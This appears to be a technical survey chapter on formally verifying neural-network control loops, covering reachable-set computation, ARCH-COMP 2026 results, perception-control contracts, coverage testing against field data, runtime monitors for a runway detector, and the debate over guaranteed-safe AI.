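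The bound of 0.15 is exact, since e = −0.1 and w = 0.01 at every step keep the state at 0.15. Random testing would probably never reach this value. If the errors are independent and uniform within their limits, the state has a standard deviation of only 0.02 and almost never exceeds 0.1. Lin and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated rover. They ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state, but missed many starting states from which the worst errors lead to a collision.

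For any fixed gain g between 0.5 and 1.5, the state settles within 0.1 + 0.05/g, which is 0.13 for the strongest actuator and 0.20 for the weakest. The next state depends linearly on g, so a verifier has to check only the two ends of the range. When the dependence on a parameter is more complicated, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) suggests branch and bound over the state and the parameter together.

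An engineer also has to decide whether g is fixed but unknown, like a manufacturing difference between motors, or can change at every step, like the effect of a fluctuating supply voltage. In this loop the final bound is 0.20 either way, because the weakest gain is the worst one whenever the state is beyond 0.1. Before that bound is reached, the two cases differ. Starting from 0, the state can reach 0.134 in ten steps with a fixed gain and 0.148 with a changing one. The worst sequence begins with a strong gain, which magnifies the sensing error, and then switches to a weak one, which slows the correction.

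With more than one state variable, a system can be stable for every fixed value of a parameter but unstable when the parameter changes over time. A swing of any fixed length gradually comes to rest, but someone standing on it can make it go higher by crouching and rising at the right moments, which changes its effective length. A proof for every fixed length therefore does not cover a changing one. Proving stability for changing parameters also covers constant ones, but the proof may fail even when the system is stable for every constant value. If a gain is fixed, an engineer can also measure it, and knowing it to within 10 per cent of 1 reduces the bound from 0.20 to 0.156.

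Delay also affects the bound. With g = 1, it rises from 0.15 to 0.23 if each command uses a reading that is three steps old, and at eight steps the loop becomes unstable. A verifier can include a known delay by storing the old readings as extra state variables. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) gives conditions under which a loop is stable for any delay, so no particular delay has to be chosen. In an example with three state variables and uncertain coefficients, the conditions held for five randomly chosen machines with delays between 0.2 and 3 seconds. The loop above could not meet any such conditions, because a delay of eight steps destabilises it.

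### Carrying a set forward

Most tools compute a set slightly larger than R_k at each step and start the next step from it. Here is one step for the loop above with g = 1, starting anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Each α is between −1 and 1.

1. Write the states as a zonotope: x = 0.5 + 0.1α₀.
2. Add the sensing error: x + e = 0.5 + 0.1α₀ + 0.1α₁.
3. Calculate the commands: u = −1 − 0.2α₀ − 0.2α₁.
4. Move the machine and add the disturbance: x' = 0.4 + 0.08α₀ − 0.02α₁ + 0.01α₂, which runs from 0.29 to 0.51.
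5. Check whether this set overlaps the failure set.
6. If the formula has too many terms, merge the smallest ones into a box. Then return to the second step.

A neural controller makes the third step harder. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Environments* (Ladner, 2024) explains how to handle each neuron by finding the range of its input, fitting a polynomial to its activation function over that range, applying the polynomial to the set, and adding the largest fitting error. If these errors changed u by up to 0.05 in the loop above, the final bound would rise from 0.15 to 0.175.

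If the computed set overlaps the failure set, the overlap may be a false alarm, and the tool can simulate individual runs to look for a real failure.

One reason the extra states accumulate is that plain ranges, used in place of formulas, miss a cancellation, as in the toy network. With plain ranges, the first command lies between −1.4 and −0.6, and x' lies between 0.25 and 0.55, a range 0.3 wide instead of 0.22. The true range is never wider than 0.3, but the computed range is 2.8 wide after 10 steps and 18.9 after 20.

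A second cause is the wrapping effect, which occurs when a tool encloses a set in a simpler shape. If a square turns by 45° at each step and the tool then draws an upright box around it, the area doubles each time and is 1,024 times too large after ten steps. Lin and colleagues measured the effect on a rover controller by comparing their own method with NNV 2.0, which boxed the set at every step. NNV's set of possibly unsafe starting states was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

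The set also grows faster as it gets wider, because a curve is harder to approximate over a wider range. Many tools use a Taylor polynomial, which matches the curve at the centre of the set but can be far off at the edges. Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the curve across the whole range. For the curve 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 gave limits 30 million times the true width, while a Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree gave limits 1.3 times the true width. In some control loops, switching to Chebyshev polynomials made it possible to prove a property that had been undecided.

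Splitting the starting set also helps, because each piece stays narrow for longer. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes "one-shot" reachability, which bounds all K steps in one calculation. This avoids the error from boxing the set at every step, but makes the calculation K times as deep. Lin and colleagues use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the failures and stores a safety value at each point of a grid. With 100 points per variable, a rover with three state variables needs a million points, but a quadrotor with twelve would need 10^24. A strict proof also needs a limit on the error between grid points.

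### Results on standard problems

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results from the annual competition for neural control loops. Four tools attempted twelve benchmarks. The table covers seven of the benchmarks and the three tools that attempted the most.

| Problem | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 50 | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
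| Simple car reaching a target | 50 | proved, 8 s | proved, 11 s | proved, 7 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 20 | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a height | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Same robot, robust training | 30 | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
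| Spacecraft docking | 40 | undecided | no result | undecided |
| Cart balancing a pole | 500 | proved for a smaller start, 227 s | undecided | no result |

The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach is several times faster on some of them. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and twelve inputs, so network size is not the main obstacle. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can grow over 500 steps. CORA succeeded after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves under 3 per cent of the original volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a starting range one hundredth as wide in each of six variables.

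The two robot rows suggest that training can matter more than the choice of tool. The robust controller was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other controller.

Most of these problems include very little uncertainty in the dynamics or feedback. The starting state varies in all of them, but mass, friction and delay are fixed. The simple car has a disturbance that changes its acceleration by at most 0.0001. JuliaReach treats this disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies over time.

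In another benchmark, VerticalCAS, a system advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The aircraft must stay safe whichever acceleration the pilot chooses, from up to three options per step. The tools instead checked a pilot who always chooses the middle option, or one who always chooses the option that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, always choosing the middle option is safe, but always choosing the other is not. Even a proof that the second behavior is safe would not cover all pilots, because the option that brings the aircraft closest now might trigger better advice a second later. Every sequence of choices could be checked individually, since ten steps allow at most 59,049.

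Changing only the controller's timing can reverse a verification result. Three tools proved that a controller brings a single pendulum into its safe range within half a second when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, models the controller as updating continuously and found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. An engineer who isn't sure how regularly the processor will run the controller should therefore include the timing in the uncertainty set.

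### A drone that glides like a seed

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to verify a more realistic machine, a centimetre-scale drone modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass every half second, and its network has only three small hidden layers. They aimed to prove that the drone always ends up close to a sloping path and stays there.

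The aerodynamic equations have so many nonlinear terms that MATLAB, the software CORA runs on, could not handle their derivatives. Kessler and colleagues simplified the equations by restricting the drone's pitch. Even then, the computed set usually grew exponentially after a few steps unless they split the starting set. CORA cannot prove properties over unlimited time, and Marabou, the other verifier they used, cannot handle differential equations, so they replaced the original aim with two simpler properties.

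Wind would carry such a drone, but the equations have no wind term, and the mass and aerodynamic coefficients are constants. Modeling a gust requires a bounded disturbance at every step, and an uncertain mass adds another parameter whose range may need splitting. An engineer could start with the mass, since it is fixed for each drone and weighing the drone can narrow the range.

### Contracts between perception and control

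When the controller relies on a camera, a proof about the whole loop seems to require a model of every image. A contract avoids this by dividing the proof in two, with an error limit ε between the parts:

- **Control:** the machine stays in the safe set if every estimate is within ε of the true state.
- **Perception:** every estimate is within ε of the true state whenever the machine is in the safe set and its surroundings are within the operational design domain.

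The two halves can rely on each other without circularity because the argument proceeds one time step at a time. If the machine starts in the safe set, its first estimate is accurate, which keeps it in the safe set for the next step, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The perception proof therefore does not have to cover states outside the safe set, since the machine never reaches them.

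The control proof can provide the specification for the perception half. In the one-variable loop with a gain between 0.5 and 1.5, the state settles within ε + 0.1, where ε is the largest error in the vision network's estimates. If the state must stay within 0.3, the estimates must never be off by more than 0.2. The control proof does not depend on how the vision network works, so the vision team can use a network of any size and retrain it without repeating that proof. But the specification allows the error to jump between its extremes at every step, which a real network may never do, so the control proof can fail for a system that is safe.

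Lin and colleagues applied the control half to the taxiing aircraft from the work on image generators. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. They measured the vision network's errors on simulated runway images and chose limits that covered a given share of them. The aircraft was provably safe when it started on the centreline and the limits covered 99.68 per cent of the errors. It was not provably safe when they covered 99.7 per cent, although it was with other settings of the same two-number controller.

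The error limit can also change over time. In Lin and colleagues' second example, a lunar rover estimates its position from camera images. In the dark, the limit on its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second, and switching on the headlights resets it to zero. For each state, Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover could drive in the dark before it might reach a state from which even perfect estimates could not guarantee safety. The rover then used its headlights only when needed.

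The perception half is usually weaker. Santa Cruz and colleagues observe that controllers designed to tolerate bounded errors generally assume the bound instead of deriving it. Their own estimators for flat objects, described earlier, do derive a bound.

### When the error limit can fail

If the evidence for ε is statistical, the safety proof applies only to runs in which every estimate stays within the limit. In the taxiing example, the error exceeded the largest limit that worked in 0.32 per cent of images. A controller that used ten images a second would use 200 in a 20-second run. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit, so that the proof does not apply, is 47 per cent. If they are not independent, it could be as high as 64 per cent. These are not accident rates, because the proof allows for the worst permitted error throughout the run and one bad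 image might do no harm.

To keep that chance below 0.1 per cent per run, the error may exceed the limit on at most 5 images in a million. By the sampling rule given earlier, showing this with 99.9 per cent confidence would take about 1.4 million independent images, none with an error above the limit. Treating a whole run as one sample needs far less data. As with the 999 sensor comparisons, the largest error in 999 independent runs gives an ε that covers the next run with at least 99.9 per cent probability, however the errors within a run are related. The runs must use the same controller, because a different one would take the aircraft to different positions, where the network would see different images.

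Another option is to prove that the machine can recover from an occasional bad estimate. In the one-variable loop with g = 1, suppose that at most one estimate in any ten consecutive steps exceeds the usual error limit of 0.1, and that its error is at most 1. A bad estimate can push the state from 0.15 to 0.33, but the next nine good estimates bring it back below 0.18. Even if this repeats forever, the state never exceeds 0.36.

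If the taxiing aircraft could tolerate the same pattern, the proof would apply unless two bad images fell within ten of each other. If errors are independent, the chance of this in a 20-second run is below 2 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for at least one bad image. But a shadow across the runway could spoil fifty images in a row. The engineer therefore needs errors recorded in sequence, because a shuffled collection of test images does not show how many bad images occur in a row.

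## Checking the assumptions against the world

A verifier cannot check whether its uncertainty set matches the world, because the set is one of its inputs. Someone has to compare the set with cases from the field. For a finished proof, the comparison has five steps:

1. Confirm that the deployed network, preprocessing and arithmetic are the ones the verifier received.
2. Collect field cases that nobody used to choose the set or to train an image generator.
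3. Look for each case in the set and count the misses.
4. Check that the property asks for the right answer everywhere in the set.
5. Find out what the system does when an assumption fails in service.

The third step depends on what kind of set the proof covers. Many image proofs, including those in the wildfire study, cover regions around stored pictures, and a new picture usually lies outside all of them. If the verifier proves the property around 940 of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, then with 95 per cent confidence it would succeed for at least 92 per cent of future pictures from the same source, but we don't know which ones. Running the verifier on each new picture would tell us, but a blur query in the wildfire study took about three hours. The ranges used in these proofs, such as the blur widths, still need a coverage test.

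### Counting misses

If n independent field cases produce no misses, the sampling rule given earlier puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the miss rate at 95 per cent confidence (a little less for small n), so 3,000 cases give a limit of about 0.1 per cent. A single miss in 3,000 cases raises the limit to 0.16 per cent, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent again takes about 4,740 cases in total, with no second miss.

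If the verifier proved the property over the whole uncertainty set, failures can occur only in cases outside the set, so an upper bound on how often those cases occur is also an upper bound on the failure rate in similar conditions.

If the team widens the range to include a missed case, it needs fresh cases to test the new range. It can't report no misses based on the old cases, because they helped to choose the range.

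Consecutive video frames are not independent cases. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames last 100 seconds, and if the lens is clean in the first frame, it is probably clean in the last. If the frames come from ten landings, the safe count is ten cases, which gives a limit of 26 per cent. This count may be too strict, because frames from the same landing differ. But even a correlation of 0.1 between them would make the 3,000 frames equivalent to about 97 independent ones, which gives a limit of 3 per cent. That correlation cannot be estimated from a test without misses.

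What counts as a case depends on the quantity being checked. When Dario and colleagues divided their runway pictures into training and validation sets, they kept all the pictures of each runway together, because a random split would have put near-copies in both. Their test set has 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways. For aircraft positions, each picture might count as a case, and a test without misses would give a limit of 0.14 per cent. For runway markings, each runway is one case, so there are only 79 and the limit is 3.7 per cent. Seasons can cause the same problem. Ten aircraft that each land four times a day produce 3,000 landings in 75 days, but those landings provide no evidence about the rest of the year.

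The team also has to sort cases by whether they fall within the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of 12,212 training pictures, or 64 per cent, were within their domain's ranges of position and attitude. A case outside the domain does not count as a miss, but if one occurs in service, nobody is enforcing the domain's limits.

### Finding a real image in a parameter box

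To check a box of sensor errors, the team compares each error with its limit. To check a parameter box, the team searches for the parameters p that best reproduce a picture taken in the field, much as one tests an image generator by searching for latent values. The proof covers the picture if some p in the box reproduces every pixel to within the allowed error η.

It helps to search first for the best p without restricting it to the box. The residual is the largest pixel difference that remains at that p. In the dimming example, the two pixels were 1 − s and 0.5 − 0.5s, with s from 0 to 0.6. The property that the first pixel stays brighter held for any η below 0.1. Here we use η = 0.05.

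| Pixels in the field picture | Best s | Residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.007 | Covered |
| 0.30 and 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 | Missed: the range of s is too narrow |
| 0.40 and 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.17 | Missed: dimming does not explain the picture |

The property still holds in the second case, although the proof does not cover it. In the third case it fails, and checking s alone would have missed the failure because 0.43 is well inside the range. A large residual usually means that the picture contains something the model leaves out, such as glare on the second pixel. It can also mean that the search stopped at a poor p, so the engineer should restart it from several places. If p is in the box and the residual is within η, the proof covers the picture even if the team has named the wrong cause, which can happen because fog and defocus can look alike.

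Valentin and colleagues use a similar fit to check a landing network's output. The network marks the runway's four corners and estimates the uncertainty of each mark. A program finds the aircraft position and attitude that best explain the marks, projects the known corners back into the picture, and measures the mismatch relative to the estimated uncertainty. In simulated faults that placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close, the mismatch was clearly larger than in ordinary pictures. (The printed algorithm has the final test the wrong way round. It rejects a result when the probability density is high, but a large mismatch has a low density.)

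Four corners supply eight coordinates, and estimating position and attitude takes six, which leaves only two for detecting a fault. If all four corners shift together, a slightly different attitude fits them almost perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly correlated errors make a fault undetectable.

### Checking the property

A transformation can change the correct output. If a camera with the LARD 2.0 geometry yaws by 1°, the runway moves about 15 pixels across the image. A perfect detector would then violate a property that requires the detected box to stay within 5 pixels of its original position, so the required position has to change as the camera moves.

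Perturbing a classifier's input may make the original label wrong. In a small human study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that the original label is no longer right for about 10 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. A proof that the label never changes would certify a mistake on those pictures. To check a parameter box, a team can render pictures at the box's limits, mix them with ordinary ones and ask people to label them all. Where people no longer give the original label, the range is too wide or the property should accept more than one answer.

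Thresholds can go out of date. Dario and colleagues set their detector's confidence threshold at 0.695 as a compromise between false detections and missed runways, and a different mix of runways might need a different threshold. Suppose a team has proved that every fire in its set scores at least 0.6, which guarantees an alert at any threshold below 0.6. If a new camera causes false alarms and the operators raise the threshold to 0.7, the proof still holds for every fire in the set, but it no longer guarantees an alert.

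### Does label error cap certified accuracy?

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) argues that uncertain labels limit how much accuracy can be certified. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. Requiring the label to stay the same in a neighbourhood around each picture increases this error, because neighbourhoods of pictures from different classes can overlap near the class boundary, and inputs in the overlap would need two labels.

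Suppose the input is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right label is A below 0.5 and B above it. The labels are certain, so the Bayes error is zero. If the predicted label must also stay the same when the input moves by up to 0.05, a classifier fails on every input within 0.05 of the point where it switches from A to B, so no classifier can exceed 90 per cent certified accuracy.

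For CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, Zhang and Sun estimate a cap of 67.49 per cent, and certified results are approaching it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 65.08 per cent, the best in its comparison, and the competition run described earlier reached about 66 per cent.

The general argument is sound, but the figure of 67.49 is much less certain. Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error at only 3 to 5 per cent for CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, so most of the loss must come from conflicts between neighbours. This loss depends on how close pictures of different classes are to each other. They infer this closeness from a smoothed density in 3,072 dimensions, where even tens of thousands of pictures are sparse, and smoothing can create overlap that isn't there. They acknowledge the objection that real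 classes may be well separated. If they are far enough apart, most of the cap disappears.

Melis and colleagues provide some evidence against the cap. One of their uncertified networks kept the right label on 73.62 per cent of pictures under a strong attack at the same radius. If the cap is correct, the attack missed a counterexample for at least one in twelve of those pictures. That is possible, but it would be a high failure rate for a strong attack.

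Label ambiguity is still worth measuring. Zhang and Sun cite a relabelling exercise in which labellers disagreed on more than a third of CIFAR-10 pictures. An engineer who finds many unproved cases among such pictures should first ask whether the property is reasonable for those pictures.

### Monitors and the gap before they react

A coverage test uses past cases, while a runtime monitor checks whether an assumption still holds as the system operates. Seshia and colleagues recommend choosing assumptions that the system can check efficiently, even if they are stronger than the proof needs.

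Dario and colleagues measured how well this works for runway detection. Their detector made an error on 20.2 per cent of the ordinary test pictures. Errors were missed runways, false detections and boxes that overlapped the runway too little. The table converts their results into shares.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
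| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Picture's appearance | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal activity | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together catch nearly half of the errors, but they also reject 41 per cent of all pictures. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. On these pictures, the first two monitors are barely better than chance, while the one that checks internal activity does about twice as well as chance. This gives some support to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), which calls the monitoring of internal features a critical gap in current methods.

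The appearance monitor was much more effective on corrupted pictures. It caught every error under the mildest electronic noise, but it also rejected nearly all the pictures the detector had handled correctly. It caught only 16 per cent of the errors under medium frosted-glass blur, so a team worried about a dirty window could not rely on it.

Even when a monitor catches a fault, the system takes time to react. During that time the original proof no longer applies and the fallback, such as handing control to a pilot, has not started. In the one-variable loop with g = 1, the state stays within 0.15 if sensing errors are at most 0.1. If a fault lets the error reach 1, the state can reach 0.33 after one step, 0.47 after two and 0.59 after three. If the state must stay within 0.5, the monitor must detect the fault and the fallback must take effect within two steps.

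A proof for this interval needs a limit on the error during the fault and a guaranteed detection time. It must also show that the fallback is safe from every state the machine could have reached by then. The runway experiment provides none of these. Its pictures were judged one at a time, so it gives no detection time, and about half of the errors would have triggered no reaction.

### The dispute over guarantees

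Researchers disagree about how far proofs can go beyond such narrow systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The approach combines a verifier and a safety specification with a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world around it.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that formal verification can give strong guarantees about the physical world, because proofs apply to symbols, the models connecting symbols to the world are rough approximations, and accurate data about starting conditions can be harder to obtain than the model. For example, engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this covered only faults in the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson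 attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

Biological models are even further from what a proof would need. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and Dickson compares this with the roughly 36 trillion cells in a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also thinks some proposals need biological modelling far beyond current science.

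Advocates reply that a world model can be conservative, allowing for more than could really happen, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. Martinez Suñe adds that the specification can limit the probability of harm without requiring that no failure ever occur. Another reader objects that Dickson attacks a broader proposal than the one advocates made. The advocates proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a far narrower problem than determining whether an arbitrary sequence could do harm.

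Evidence from narrow systems supports parts of both positions. A proof over an uncertainty set, combined with 3,000 independent landings without a miss, shows with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. Dickson would call this an estimate, while under Martinez Suñe's reading, a limit of this kind would satisfy the proposal. Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "guarantee", but Dickson is right that the link between the proof and the world depends on measurement.

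Conservative models work well when a few measured quantities determine the input, as with a range sensor, but less well for cameras. In the cart-pole system, the verifier lost most of its proofs when it allowed for the image generator's errors.

The case for designing systems to be verified is stronger. Melis and colleagues first trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks. Given 1,000 seconds per picture, the verifier certified none of the first ten. They then trained a second network of the same design to imitate the first on attacked pictures while keeping its interval bounds tight. The verifier certified 65.08 per cent of pictures for the second network, but ordinary accuracy fell from 88.67 to 79.21 per cent. A team would have to decide whether the proofs are worth the extra mistakes.

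Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a given machine is the one described in the proof. Comparing checksums is enough for a network file but not for the hardware, since two analog chips with the same design can give different outputs.

In 2024 Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems but not, in the near term, with modelling the world. AI has since helped substantially with proofs, and the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition was written largely with an AI coding agent. Collecting evidence about the world is harder to speed up, because testing coverage at this level still requires 3,000 independent landings, however capable the AI system is.

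For large general models, most of the five steps fail. A chatbot has no short list of operating conditions. Its users change their questions in response to its answers, and attackers look for inputs that no sample contains, so 3,000 past conversations cannot bound the rate of future misses. Whether a message does harm also depends on what people do after reading it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, says that the approach addresses AI systems that might be able to model and exploit human psychology. One commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The simplest over-approximation allows a reader to do anything after any message, but then every message could lead to harm and the verifier would reject them all.

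Runtime monitoring is still useful when a guarantee is conditional, because a monitor can show whether the condition still holds. This answers the objection, in another comment on the same reply, that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The commenter also doubts that anyone can build useful over-approximations, which is harder to answer for general models.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. But NP-completeness describes the worst case. Verifying neural networks is also NP-hard, yet the best tools solve most competition problems. For general models, the lack of a precise property to verify and of a testable world model seems a bigger obstacle than computing time.

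Engineers can still prove more limited claims about the systems around a general model. They could verify a synthesiser's check against a list of forbidden sequences, or have the model supply a proof with each program it writes and use a small trusted checker to confirm the proof. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to develop verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

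### What a verification report should state

A reader needs Seshia and colleagues' three inputs to a proof (the system, its environment and the property) and also the evidence that connects them to the deployed machine. The example entries below describe an imagined runway detector.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Network file and checksum, 8-bit weights, cropping and normalisation included |
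| Property | The box contains the whole runway and is at most 1.5 times as wide; confidence threshold 0.7, set in March 2026 |
| Uncertainty set | Yaw within ±2°, blur up to 1.5 pixels wide and ±0.01 on every pixel, all varying together |
| Source of the ranges | Navigation records, lens tests and the camera's datasheet |
| Models relied on | Flat runway; largest pixel error 0.008 on 400 held-out pictures |
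| Verifier and guarantee | Name, version and settings; worst case, with a margin for rounding |
| Results | 1,000 starting pictures: 940 proved, 12 refuted, 48 timed out after an hour |
| Coverage | 3,000 landings on 400 runways, one picture each, no misses: limits of 0.1% for landings and 0.75% for runways, at 95% confidence |
| Left out | Fog, drops on the window, parallel runways |
| Monitoring | Share of errors caught, share of correct results rejected, longest detection time, fallback |
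| Changes that require a new proof | Retraining, a new lens, a higher threshold |

The 12 refuted cases should be published with their counterexamples, so that others can run the network on them and judge whether those pictures could occur. If the guarantee is probabilistic, the entry also needs the distribution of inputs and the coverage and confidence percentages. The title and summary should also include the ranges, because "verified against camera motion" could describe a proof for a hundredth of a millimetre or a statistical certificate for 10 centimetres.
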